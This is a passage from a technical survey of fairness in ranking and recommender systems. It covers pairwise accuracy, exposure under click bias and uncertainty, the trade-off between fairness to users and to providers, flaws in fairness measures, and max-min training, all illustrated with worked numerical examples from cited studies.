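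Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, raise the same objection for loans. In their example, people who would default have the same score distribution in both groups. Among people who would repay, one group's scores are spread evenly over the upper range, while the other group's are mostly very high but sometimes low. Pairwise accuracy is equal across the groups because the second group's very high and low scores balance out. Yet a bank that lends only to people with very high scores would approve far more good borrowers from the second group. Vogel and colleagues instead require equal error rates at chosen points in the score range. This brings back thresholds, but only where the bank might set them.

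A recent alternative is to count only the pairs near the top. *FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measures between-group accuracy among, for example, the 10% of people with the highest scores. The method changes only the disadvantaged group's highest scores, moving each to the score of the person at the same relative rank in the other group. The share of scores moved controls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. When the researchers counted all pairs, FairPOT was more accurate than three other adjustment methods at every size of gap on bank marketing data and COMPAS.

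For the top of the list, the researchers also tested FairPOT on 43,945 clinical records used to predict autism, which doctors had diagnosed in 3.1% of the boys and men and 1.0% of the girls and women. Both accuracy and fairness improved over the original model. Part of the gain may come from the second model that FairPOT started from, which the researchers had trained specifically for accuracy at the top. The measure also excludes anyone outside the top 10%. If a model leaves 90 of 100 girls with autism out of the top 10% but ranks the other ten correctly, its measured accuracy for girls is perfect.

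Pairs can also differ in how much a mistake matters. *Fair Pairs* (Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner, 2024) weights each wrongly ordered pair by the squared difference in skill, so ranking someone above a person five points better counts 25 times as much as ranking them above a person one point better. This weighting requires a numerical measure of skill, which clicks do not provide.

Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, instead rank people by the size of the model's error. A lender might reject equal shares of two groups and still make most of its largest errors in one of them. On US mortgage data, the distribution of errors differed significantly between groups for all four types of model they tested. Their measure needs no threshold, but it doesn't show whether the errors change anyone's position in a ranking.

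### Items that never enter a comparison

Pairwise accuracy covers only the candidates the system retrieves. Suppose two groups of sellers each have 100 relevant products, and the retrieval stage returns 80 from one group and 20 from the other. If the ranker places every retrieved relevant product above every irrelevant one, pairwise accuracy is 100% for both groups, although 80 relevant products from the second group cannot be shown to users. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the retrieval stage is in some sense fair.

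Wang and Joachims (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, call such a set of candidates "irrecoverably unfair", since no later ranking can restore what is missing. They propose a separate quota for each group. The designer decides how many relevant items each group should have among the candidates on average, and the method finds the smallest quota that reaches this number with high probability. If the first-stage model predicts relevance poorly for one group, that group needs a larger quota. The second stage then has more items to rank and slows down, which gives the company a reason to improve the model.

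A small group can still produce many pairs. Ten relevant women and 1,000 irrelevant men form 10,000 pairs, but the result depends on the scores of only ten women, so an auditor should not treat the pairs as independent. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that fairness audits in general should replace fixed limits on a gap with statistical tests suited to the size of each group.

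### Selecting items instead of ordering them

*Fairness Through Regularization for Learning to Rank* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) translates equal opportunity more literally. For every search and every item, the system decides whether to return the item, for example by showing the top five. Equal opportunity then requires relevant items from each group to have the same chance of being returned, averaged over all searches. This turns ranking back into multi-label classification, with each search as a possible label for an item. Equalized odds is again a separate condition, which also requires irrelevant items from each group to have the same chance of being returned.

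Either translation can be satisfied while the other is violated. Suppose again that each search has ten applicants, one of them relevant, and that employers see the top five.

| Place of relevant men | Place of relevant women | Pairwise accuracy (men, women) | Returned (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1st | Always 5th | 100%, 56% | 100%, 100% |
| Always 5th | Always 6th | 56%, 44% | 100%, 0% |

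In the first case, selection is perfectly fair even though relevant men always rank above relevant women. In the second, a small difference in pairwise accuracy determines who is seen at all. Selection is the better test when there is a real cut-off, such as a fixed number of interviews, while pairwise accuracy is more informative when viewers may stop reading at any point.

Konstantinov and Lampert train rankers with a penalty on the difference between the groups' average scores among relevant items. In a test on 652 searches for scientific papers, with groups defined by how established the authors were, the penalty reduced the equal opportunity gap by as much as 46% to 48%, depending on where the researchers divided the groups, without a significant loss of ranking quality. On about a million web questions, with groups defined by the ending of the website's address, the largest reductions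 were 55% when the smaller group had 32% of the passages and 19% when it had 5%. These are the best results over many penalty strengths, so the average reductions are a safer guide to what a designer could expect. They were 32% to 37% for the paper searches, and 36% and 10% respectively for the web questions.

The condition averages over searches, so a group can lose in some searches and gain in others, as it can under fairness of exposure. Konstantinov and Lampert also tried applying the penalty to each search separately, but this reduced the overall gap much less. When each search has few relevant items, there is also little to equalize within it.

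## When relevance scores and attention estimates are wrong

Making exposure proportional to relevance requires estimating how relevant each item is and how much attention each position attracts. Platforms often estimate relevance from clicks. But people click only on items they see, so past rankings influence later scores.

### How clicks mislead

*Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes a news site that starts the day with 20 articles in random order and then ranks them by how many people have read each one. If the first visitor reads the third article, the next visitor sees it at the top, where it collects more clicks. Even with unlimited visitors, the counts do not converge on the share of people who want to read each article. A missing click is also ambiguous, because the visitor may have rejected the article or never noticed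 it.

Suppose articles A and B each interest 30% of readers, and the site always puts A first. Everyone looks at the first article and half look at the second.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Visitors who see the article | 1,000 | 500 |
| Clicks | 300 | 150 |
| Relevance estimated from raw clicks | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Weight of each click | 1 | 2 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.30 | 0.30 |

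The raw estimates would also mislead an auditor. A gets twice as much exposure as B and appears to be twice as relevant, so exposure looks proportional to relevance. It would also look proportional if B always came first, because an item's click rate here is its relevance times its exposure, and equally relevant items therefore have the same ratio of exposure to click rate in any order.

The correction in the last two rows divides each click by the probability that the viewer saw the item. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) prove in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that this removes position bias on average if every relevant item has some chance of being seen and the probabilities are correct. They estimate the probabilities with a small experiment that moves results from different ranks to the top at random. Google's random pairs, described earlier, avoid the same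 bias by randomising what users see. Morik and colleagues build the correction into FairCo because its bonus for underexposed items would otherwise depend on distorted estimates of merit.

Both conditions can fail. An item that nobody scrolls down to has no clicks to reweight, so the correction cannot help it. If 1% of viewers see an item, each click counts 100 times, so one extra click among 1,000 viewers raises the item's estimated relevance by 0.1. If the estimated probabilities of being seen are wrong, some of the bias remains. For example, if the news site used the conventional weight of 0.63 for second place, B's estimate would be 0.24 instead of 0.30.

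Learning the probabilities from ordinary click records is also unreliable. In *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023), the probabilities learned from a real search engine's clicks did not fall steadily down the list, possibly because the data contained invalid clicks and deliberate attacks. The researchers instead used fixed click weights that rose from 1 for the first result to 2.51 for the tenth.

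Even a perfect correction removes only the effect of position. If employers who see equally qualified women and men click less often on the women, the corrected relevance scores will still be lower for the women.

### Fairness when merit is uncertain

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, argue that uncertainty about merit is a main cause of unfairness. If two applicants have grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8, the first is only slightly more likely to be the better employee, yet a system that sorts by grades always ranks the first one higher. Their rule requires each person or item to appear in the top k with the same probability that it belongs there, given the evidence. A looser version requires only a fraction φ of that probability.

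Suppose that, given the evidence, applicant A's merit could be 5, 7 or 9 and applicant B's could be 4, 6 or 8, with all nine combinations equally likely. A is better in six of the nine, so A should come first in two thirds of the lists and B in one third. With φ = 0.5, B has to come first in at least a sixth of the lists. Sorting by average merit would always put A first. For each list, Thompson sampling draws a merit for each applicant according to these probabilities and sorts by the draws, which satisfies the full rule.

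If the employer interviews only the top-ranked applicant, that person's average merit is 7 when the system sorts by average merit and 6.67 under the fair rule. With perfect information, the employer would always interview the better applicant, and the average would be 7.56. Perfect information would thus raise the average by 0.56 for an employer who sorts by average merit and by 0.89 for one who follows the fair rule. Singh and colleagues see the larger gain as an advantage of the fair rule, because it gives the employer more reason to learn about applicants whose merit is hard to judge.

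The rule depends on who is better but not by how much. If A is certain to be better than B, even by a tiny margin, A can come first every time, the kind of outcome equal exposure was meant to prevent. An applicant with a 1% chance of being brilliant and a 99% chance of being useless can come ahead of a reliable one in only 1% of lists, however large the possible benefit. Singh and colleagues reply that an employer who wants to take such risks should define merit differently, for example as the probability of outstanding success.

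Random draws are also harder to accept when there is only one job, because one applicant ends up with nothing and outsiders can hardly check that the draw was fair. Singh and colleagues reply that preferring a grade average of 3.91 to one of 3.90 is also essentially random, though easier to defend. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) suggests that this problem is common in hiring. It compared rankings based on a single score with sets of rankings that allow for uncertainty. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, agreement was 0.15 to 0.23 for three of the four jobs shown and 0.71 for the fourth.

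Singh and colleagues tested their rule on film ratings, treating a film's average rating as its merit. Full fairness lowered DCG by less than one percentage point of its maximum, and by at most 2% under other settings. They then built a system that recommended papers to participants at a 2020 data-mining conference. It sorted papers by estimated relevance for 213 users and used Thompson sampling for 248.

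The fair version roughly halved the number of papers with the least exposure and lowered the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, from 0.330 to 0.300. Users in both groups looked at about 54 papers on average. Those with the fair version read fewer abstracts (2.7 compared with 3.7) and added fewer papers to their calendars (0.9 compared with 1.4), but saved more bookmarks. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the trial had too few users to rule out a sizeable loss of engagement. The researchers also had to assume how uncertain each paper's relevance was, so the result does not show that the added exposure went to papers that deserved it.

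### When one group's merit is harder to predict

Uncertainty becomes a group fairness problem when a model's predictions are less certain for one group than for others. In *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, Rastogi and Joachims (2023) imagine a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. Its staff read applications in order of each applicant's predicted chance of being qualified.

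| Applicants | Number | Predicted chance | Expected number qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, strong prediction | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Majority, weak prediction | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
| Minority | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

The predictions are calibrated within each group. But staff can fill every place from the first row, so they never read an application from any of the 200 qualified minority applicants.

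Rastogi and Joachims propose that, for every k, the top k applicants should include the same expected share of each group's qualified applicants. This is equal opportunity at every cut-off, and calibrated predictions are enough to check it. Here the college would admit 42% of the qualified applicants in each group, or 416 from the majority and 84 from the minority. However, staff would have to read about 1,300 applications instead of 560. The method also assumes that staff recognise every qualified applicant whose application they read.

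Dividing exposure fairly over a whole list does not achieve the same thing. In another example, 25 people are candidates for a medical trial. Detailed test results are available to the model for 17 of them but not for the other eight, and the model's estimates put the number of eligible people at four in each group. Making exposure proportional to relevance over all 25 places fills the top four mostly with people from the smaller group. The share of eligible people who reach the top four then differs between the groups by 58 percentage points. The gap is 29 points with Thompson sampling and 15 with Rastogi and Joachims's method.

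### When attention is unknown

Position weights can also be wrong for particular lists, because an item that stands out changes how much attention its neighbours get. If a system sometimes shows such a list, nobody can tell whether its overall division of exposure is fair. The error also affects later relevance scores, because an item that got more attention than assumed will seem too relevant after the system corrects the item's clicks for position.

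*Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* reduces the problem with a method called FELIX, which starts from a table of each item's probability of getting each position. Designers can usually split such a table into ordinary rankings in many ways. FELIX splits it, keeps the rankings without conspicuous items, recombines the others into a new table and splits that again. Each item keeps the same chance of getting each position, so expected DCG and fairness under the assumed weights stay the same.

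The researchers tested FELIX on searches for academic papers. They counted a paper as conspicuous if its citation count was more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average of the ten papers shown. After 20 rounds, the chance of showing a list with such a paper had fallen from 39% to 20%, so attention remained unknown for a fifth of the lists. The researchers did not observe any readers. FELIX is also less useful for comparing two groups, because the fair table combines only two rankings and leaves little to rearrange.

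Even for ordinary lists, the choice of weights can change which group appears to get more exposure. Suppose a list of six has women in places 1, 5 and 6 and men in places 2 to 4. With the usual logarithmic weights, the women get 12% more exposure than the men. With the click weights from the search-engine study, attention falls more slowly, to 84% of its first-place level in second place and about 54% in sixth. The men then get 5% more exposure, so a designer seeking equal exposure would promote women instead of men.

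Auditors can check for this risk by comparing the share of each group's members that appears in the top k, for every k. If one group's share is at least as large as the other's at every k, that group has at least as much average exposure under any weights that decrease down the list. Changing the weights can reverse which group has more average exposure only if the group with the larger share changes at some k, as it does at third place here.

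### Do fair rankings change whom people hire?

The experiment by Sühr and colleagues, described earlier, showed that re-ranking raises women's share of first choices much more than their share of all four choices. It also tested equal exposure directly by showing some of the stand-in employers the ten workers in random order. Others saw the same profiles with the sexes swapped, so that three men competed with seven women. All ten workers fitted on one page, and participants read that an algorithm had ranked the workers partly by how likely they were to do the job successfully.

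The table shows the minority's share of all four choices, first when the minority was three women and then when it was three men with the same profiles.

| Job | Site's own order | Random order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving house | 23.3%, 26.2% | 27.3%, 29.7% | 28.5%, 30.9% |
| Event staffing | 29.9%, 25.4% | 30.5%, 26.9% | 32.4%, 27.6% |
| Shopping | 28.5%, 25.6% | 31.3%, 28.6% | 32.9%, 28.7% |

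Women made up 30% of the workers and received an average of 27% to 31% of the choices when the order was random. But their share varied widely between profiles, from 17% to 46% for the moving job.

The effect of sex depended on the job. In event staffing and shopping, women did better than men with identical profiles, but in moving they did worse, whichever order participants saw. The difference between moving and event staffing was statistically significant. Re-ranking raised the chances of whichever sex was in the minority, but it did not remove employers' preferences about who should do which job. An earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, which Sühr and colleagues cite, also found that including more candidates from an underrepresented group corrected bias for some jobs but not others.

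Participants acting as employers also had their own ideas of fairness. In a sample of written explanations, about 12% of participants said they had tried to choose equal numbers of women and men. Some deliberately favoured one sex for one job and the other sex for another to compensate. Men under 35 with lower incomes and no degree chose fewer women, while women with the same characteristics chose more. These subgroup results are exploratory, and the participants were paid online workers with no real job to fill.

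Newer evidence from real recruiters is less controlled. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs at the Danish job portal Jobindex, where recruiters can consult a list of 100 recommended candidates before searching for more. Names, photographs and gender are hidden. The table divides women's selection rate by men's, so 1 means parity.

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
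| Top recommendations, as many as the recruiter contacted | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the recommendations | 0.85 |
| Of these, contacted from the recommended list | 0.79 |
| Of these, found by later searches | 0.88 |

Recruiters partly corrected a list that favoured men. Kaya and Bogers conclude that combining recommendations with human searches gives the fairest results, but recruiters chose when to check the list, so the kinds of job may explain the difference. The ratios compare everyone in the database, qualified or not. The study did not test a fair re-ranking, and Jobindex does not know who was hired.

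### From being seen to being chosen

An applicant's chance of being chosen is the chance of being seen times the chance of being chosen once seen. Equal exposure can equalise only the first factor. Suppose 55% of qualified women and 55% of qualified men are seen, but employers choose 30% of the women they see and 40% of the men. Then 16.5% of the qualified women and 22% of the qualified men are chosen. To compensate for how employers choose and raise the women's chance to 22%, the system would have to show 73% of the qualified women.

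A group's exposure can also go mostly to its unqualified members. A platform can therefore claim to offer an equal opportunity to be considered if it measures exposure among qualified people and the result holds under realistic attention weights. It needs evidence of whom employers choose before it can claim to offer an equal opportunity to be hired.

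## Fairness to users and to providers in recommender systems

When an employer searches for applicants, there is in principle one true order of relevance. In a recommender system, the true order differs for each user, because people want different things from the same catalogue. The system also has little data about these orders. *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2023) used data on 1,859 users of the music site Last.fm and 2,823 artists, and 98.6% of possible user-artist pairs had no recorded interaction. Most systems fill such gaps by collaborative filtering, which predicts that people will like what others with similar past behaviour liked.

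The gaps also affect audits, because tests usually count an item as irrelevant if the data contain no sign that the user liked it. Rampisela (2025) warns in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that this underestimates how good a system is. If a user would enjoy all ten recommended songs but the data record only four of them, only 40% of the recommendations count as correct. A group that leaves fewer records can therefore seem worse served than it is.

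### Who can be treated unfairly

A recommender that learns from each user's own behaviour can still be unfair to groups. In *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, Burke (2017) imagines a job site where men click more optimistically on high-paying jobs than women do. A system that learns from these clicks could show women lower-paid jobs than it shows equally qualified men.

Burke separates fairness to users from fairness to providers, and gives examples of systems that need one or both:

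- Users only: a bank recommends its own credit products, so no competing providers are involved.
- Providers only: members of the charity site Kiva lend money interest-free to entrepreneurs through local partners. The members gain nothing directly, so fairness would concern how the money is spread across the partners.
- Both: a rental site might want to show minority tenants similar properties to those it shows white tenants, and also to refer well-qualified tenants to minority landlords as often as to white ones.

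Providers have to wait for suitable users to arrive. A highly qualified candidate for a job at a minority-owned business may rarely visit the site, so the system has to recommend the job when they do. The survey *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) found that the large majority of research considers fairness to either users or providers, but not both.

### Quality for users and exposure for providers

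User-side group fairness requires recommendations to be equally good, on average, for each group of users. A common measure of quality is NDCG, which divides the DCG of a user's list by the highest DCG possible for that user, so that a perfect list scores 1 for every user.

The closest standard fairness notion depends on how the auditor measures quality. Equal recall, the share of a user's relevant items that the system recommends, resembles equal opportunity. Equal precision, the share of recommended items that are relevant, resembles the requirement that approved women and approved men repay equally often. Precision has a similar problem with base rates. In a list of ten recommendations, precision cannot exceed 20% for a user with two relevant items but can reach 100% for a user with ten. A perfect recommender may therefore violate equal precision, but it always satisfies equal NDCG.

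Provider-side group fairness requires each group of providers to get a fair share of the total exposure across all users' lists. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) notes that the provider can be treated as a protected attribute of the items, so the exposure constraints for rankings apply. *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (2020) defines provider fairness as an equal chance of exposure for all providers. As in a single ranking, this definition resembles demographic parity, while exposure proportional to relevance has no exact counterpart among the standard criteria.

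Because the total covers all users, individual lists can be very uneven. A jazz label can get its fair share even if it appears only in the lists of jazz fans. A good mix in every list doesn't guarantee fairness to providers either. Burke notes that a system could show everyone the same few items from a protected group and never show items from the group's other providers.

### When tastes differ

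Demographic parity on the user side would require women and men to get the same distribution of recommendations. Suppose a site recommends one film to each of ten women and ten men. Eight of the women and two of the men want a romance, and everyone else wants an action film.

| Recommendations | Satisfied women | Satisfied men |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's preferred film | 10 | 10 |
| The romance for everyone | 8 | 2 |
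| Each film for half of each group | at most 7 | at most 7 |

Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, reject demographic parity for recommendations because treating men and women equally can still serve them unequally or poorly. In one example, identical recommendations serve women far better than men, and showing each film to half of each group disappoints at least three people in each group. In the film ratings Yao and Huang studied, women gave musicals an average of 3.79 out of 5 and men gave them 3.58.

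Parity is easier to defend when recommendations affect something everyone values. On Burke's job site, parity might mean showing equally qualified women and men jobs with similar salaries, even if the jobs themselves and the users' clicks differ. But some users would accept less pay for flexible hours or a shorter commute, so even this rule can override their preferences.

### Comparing errors instead of recommendations

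Yao and Huang compare the system's errors. Their systems predict the rating that each user would give each item. For item j, let wⱼ be the average predicted rating minus the average true rating among women, and mⱼ the same difference among men. Each measure is an average over all items:

- Value unfairness: the average of |wⱼ − mⱼ|.
- Absolute unfairness: the average of ||wⱼ| − |mⱼ||, which ignores the direction of the errors.
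- Underestimation unfairness: the average of |max(0, −wⱼ) − max(0, −mⱼ)|.
- Overestimation unfairness: the average of |max(0, wⱼ) − max(0, mⱼ)|.

Underestimation matters most when users lose a lot by missing a recommendation, such as when a top student never hears about a subject in which she would excel. Overestimation matters more when users spend a lot of time checking each recommendation.

Suppose a university predicts how students will rate three courses.

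| Course | Women: true, predicted | Men: true, predicted | Value | Absolute | Under | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.5, 2.5 | 4.0, 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Statistics | 3.5, 3.0 | 3.5, 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Literature | 4.0, 4.5 | 3.0, 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | | | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Women like literature more than men do, but the system overestimates both groups' ratings by half a point, so all four measures are zero for that course. Perfect predictions would make every measure zero for every course but would not achieve demographic parity, since women's true ratings average 3.67 and men's 3.50.

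The four measures overlap. Value unfairness is always the sum of underestimation and overestimation unfairness, as in the table, and absolute unfairness can never exceed it. All four average the errors within each group, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the system rates half the women two points too high and the other half two points too low, wⱼ is zero and its predictions for women look perfect. Yao and Huang say that absolute unfairness would be high in such a case, but their formula doesn't capture these errors. An auditor could fix this by taking the absolute value of each user's error before averaging.

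Yao and Huang tested the measures on simulated ratings of 300 courses by 400 students. The simulated students rated courses truthfully, but few of the women liked science and technology, and women and men tended to rate different kinds of courses. These imbalances were enough to make the predictions unfair. Adding value unfairness to the training loss as a penalty reduced it from 0.65 to 0.25 and reduced the squared prediction error from 0.32 to 0.13. A demographic parity penalty raised value unfairness to 0.70.

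The gains were much smaller on real film ratings by 2,953 users, where the penalty reduced value unfairness only from 0.234 to 0.223 and left the error almost unchanged. The measures also assume that ratings reflect what people want. A woman may rate a programming course low because the class was unwelcoming, and the system would then count as accurate if it stopped recommending programming to her.

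### When providers gain at the expense of one group of users

A small market shows how fairness to providers can conflict with fairness to users. Two women and two men each see one recommendation. Provider A offers items A1 and A2, and provider B offers B1 and B2. The table gives each item's relevance to each user.

| User | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
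| Woman 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Man 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Man 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Everyone's favourite item comes from provider A, so B gets no exposure if the system recommends each user's favourite. To give B half the exposure, the system has to show B's items in two of the four places. Switching a woman to B lowers the relevance of her recommendation by 0.2, whereas switching a man lowers his by 0.6. A system that maximises total relevance under this constraint will therefore switch both women.

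| Rule | Exposure of A and B | Average relevance for women | Average relevance for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best item for each user | 4, 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Equal exposure, highest total relevance | 2, 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Equal exposure, equal relevance for women and men | 2, 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The whole loss falls on women because they mind B's items least. To make the sexes equally well off, the system can show B's items to each woman on 75% of her visits and to each man on 25% of his. Compared with the second rule, women gain 0.05 and men lose 0.15.

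The conflict is smaller if exposure only has to be proportional to relevance. A's items have twice the total relevance of B's, so B should get a third of the exposure. If the system again does this with the smallest possible loss of relevance, average relevance is 0.77 for women and still 0.90 for men.

Burke suggests that a platform could first make its recommendations fair to users and then pass them to a separate mechanism that makes them fair to providers, but leaves open how the two steps affect each other. In this market, the original recommendations are fair to users, and correcting them for providers creates the gap between women and men.

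Promoting fairness to providers can make recommendations much worse for users in real data too. Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2024) re-ranked the Last.fm recommendations of a modern collaborative filtering system to favour artists who had received little exposure (*Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?*). The share of artists who appeared in at least one user's top ten rose from about 45% to 66%, but average NDCG fell from 0.261 to 0.115. The re-ranking method was simple, so a better one might reduce NDCG less. The study did not compare groups of users.

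### Popularity bias

Popularity bias is the tendency of recommender systems to favour items that are already popular. It concerns how exposure is distributed over items, regardless of who provides them, so it can exist without any gap between groups. If a music site gives half of all exposure to one female star and half to one male star, women and men get equal exposure as groups, but every other artist gets none. Popularity bias disadvantages a group when that group's items are less popular to begin with.

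A recommender system that often recommends popular items is not necessarily biased. Rampisela gives the example of blockbuster films, which suit more people than niche films do. Showing niche films to everyone would spread exposure more evenly but leave many users dissatisfied.

A system can make good recommendations without concentrating on a few items. On the Last.fm data, two systems had almost the same average NDCG, 0.223 and 0.219, but the first recommended 43% of the artists to at least one user and the second 68%. A system that recommended only the most popular artists covered about 1% of them and had an NDCG of 0.063.

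### Equal groups, unequal individuals

A system can serve groups equally well on average and still serve individuals very unequally. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of inequality on data about films, job titles and music. They tested four language models as recommenders, each with and without information about users' sensitive attributes. They grouped users by combinations of three attributes, such as gender, age and occupation, and calculated each user's NDCG for a list of ten items. They then calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone fares equally well, once across the groups' average scores and once across individual users' scores.

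The table shows the results for GLM-4-9B, which generally had the best recommendations, without information about sensitive attributes.

| Data | Users tested | Groups | Gini between groups | Gini between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 620 | 12 | 0.130 | 0.705 |
| Jobs | 523 | 36 | 0.828 | 0.956 |
| Music | 16,611 | 29 | 0.162 | 0.462 |

For films and music, outcomes were roughly equal between groups but not between individuals. Inequality within groups was almost as high as overall inequality between individuals. The gaps between groups grew when the researchers used more attributes to define the groups. No measure of individual fairness ranked the models in the same order as a group measure on all three datasets, so neither kind of measure can replace the other.

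The individual figures also reflect luck, so they do not prove that the system treated anyone unfairly. In the film data, 38% of users had a relevant film in their list. The other 62% had an NDCG of zero, which by itself makes the Gini coefficient at least 0.62. A system that gave every user the same 38% chance of a relevant film would produce this result too.

Luck also affects the group figures for jobs. Only 5.4% of users had a relevant job title in their list, and the median group had seven members. If every user had the same 5.4% chance, a group of seven would have a 68% chance of getting no relevant recommendation. The high Gini coefficient between groups is therefore weak evidence that the system favoured some of them.

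Unequal recommendation quality violates individual fairness only if the users are similar. In *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) object that some existing measures compare the quality of recommendations without accounting for whether the users are similar, and that another compares the items similar users see without accounting for whether those users like the items. The researchers propose pairwise user unfairness (PUF), which multiplies the difference in recommendation quality between two users by the similarity of their past behaviour, and averages the result over all pairs.

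PUF can make a bad system look fair, because differences between users are small when almost everyone gets poor recommendations. In a test of seven systems on video recommendations, the worst had an NDCG of 0.009, compared with 0.038 for the best. Yet it had the best PUF score, 0.0001, compared with 0.0002 or 0.0003 for the others. The Gini coefficient divides by average quality, and by that measure the same system was the least fair of the seven.

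### Measures that cannot be taken at face value

In their 2023 study, Rampisela and colleagues examined measures of how evenly a system spreads exposure over individual items. Many of these measures nominally run from 0 to 1 but cannot reach one or both ends. An example is Jain's index, which is meant to be 1 when exposure is perfectly even:

Jain's index = (total number of recommendations)² / (number of items × sum of the squares of each item's number of recommendations)

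In the small market, four users each see one item. If the system shows A1 and A2 twice each, the index is 4² / (4 × (2² + 2²)) = 0.5. If the catalogue had four more items that nobody sees, the same recommendations would score 0.25.

| Recommendations to four users | Index with 4 items | Index with 8 items | Rescaled index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same item for everyone | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Two items, twice each | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
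| A different item for everyone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |

With eight items and four recommendations, no system can score above 0.5, so an auditor who does not know this could mistake the best possible result for a mediocre one. The worst possible result never scores 0. Rampisela and colleagues correct both problems by subtracting the lowest possible score and dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. The last column shows this rescaled index, which is the same for both catalogues.

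Other measures fail in other ways:

- Entropy, which measures how evenly recommendations are spread, involves the logarithm of each item's share of them. If the system never recommends some item, its share is zero and the logarithm is undefined. This happened for every system on every dataset in the study. Counting only the recommended items solves the problem.
- The fraction of satisfied items counts how many items get at least an equal share of the recommendations, rounded down. If there are fewer recommendations than items, that share is rounded down to zero, so any recommendations look perfectly fair.
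- One measure compares each user's list with a random one. When each user gets a single list, it depends only on the number of users, items and places, so all seven systems had exactly the same score on a given dataset.

Even measures that work can give the same system very different scores. One system's recommendations on the Last.fm data scored 0.13 on Jain's index and 0.76 on the corrected entropy, although both run from 0 (least fair) to 1 (most fair). The measures mostly agreed on which systems were fairer, so they are more useful for comparing systems on the same data than for judging one system alone.

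Measures that combine fairness with relevance are even less reliable. In a 2024 study, Rampisela and colleagues simulated 1,000 users who all saw the same ten items, which were relevant to only one user. They then replaced these items step by step until each user had ten relevant items that nobody else saw. Ordinary measures of relevance and of fairness rose from about 0 to 1. Five combined measures, for which 0 is the best score, never went above 0.0015, so even the starting point, where the list was useless to almost everyone, scored as nearly perfect.

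## Methods for fairer recommendations

A platform can make its recommendations fairer by changing how it trains its model (in-processing) or by re-ranking the lists that a trained model produces (post-processing). Changing the training requires access to the model, and usually a new training run whenever the platform changes its definition of fairness. Re-ranking requires only the model's scores, but it inherits any errors in them.

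### Penalties on group differences

The simplest training method, used in several of the earlier examples, adds a penalty to the model's loss for the gap between groups. The gap can be in prediction errors, as in Yao and Huang's method, or in pairwise accuracy, as in Google's. Only some of the training data needs group labels, which helps when a platform knows who sells each item but not the seller's sex or ethnicity. But as noted for FairMT, training can also close the gap by making results worse for the better-served group.

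### Max-min training

Max-min training avoids this by trying to improve the result for the worst-off group, whatever happens to the others. *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies it to groups of items, such as news categories or the products of one seller. The method minimises the total prediction loss while keeping each group's loss within a set limit. A group's loss is high when the model gives low scores to items from that group that users went on to click.

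Large models learn from small batches of data, and the worst-off group in a batch may not be the worst-off group overall. Suppose two models have these losses for groups A and B.

| | Batch 1 (A, B) | Batch 2 (A, B) | All data (A, B) | Worst group, all data | Worst group, batch by batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 6, 2 | 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Model 2 | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

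Model 2 treats the groups equally and has the lower loss for the worst-off group. But training that adds up the worst loss in each batch selects model 1.

Xu and colleagues analyse a smoother objective that raises each group's loss to a power. When the losses are squared, model 2 has the lower loss on all the data (32 compared with 40), but model 1 has the lower loss when it is calculated batch by batch (20 compared with 32). They call the resulting distance from the best solution the Jensen gap, and prove that it grows as batches get smaller and the number of groups increases.

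FairDual gives each group a weight and minimises the weighted sum of the losses. If the weights are fixed, the sums for the batches add up to the sum over all the data. After each batch, FairDual updates the weights using a running estimate of how far each group has fallen behind. Because the weights keep changing, some bias remains, but its upper bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves the bound.

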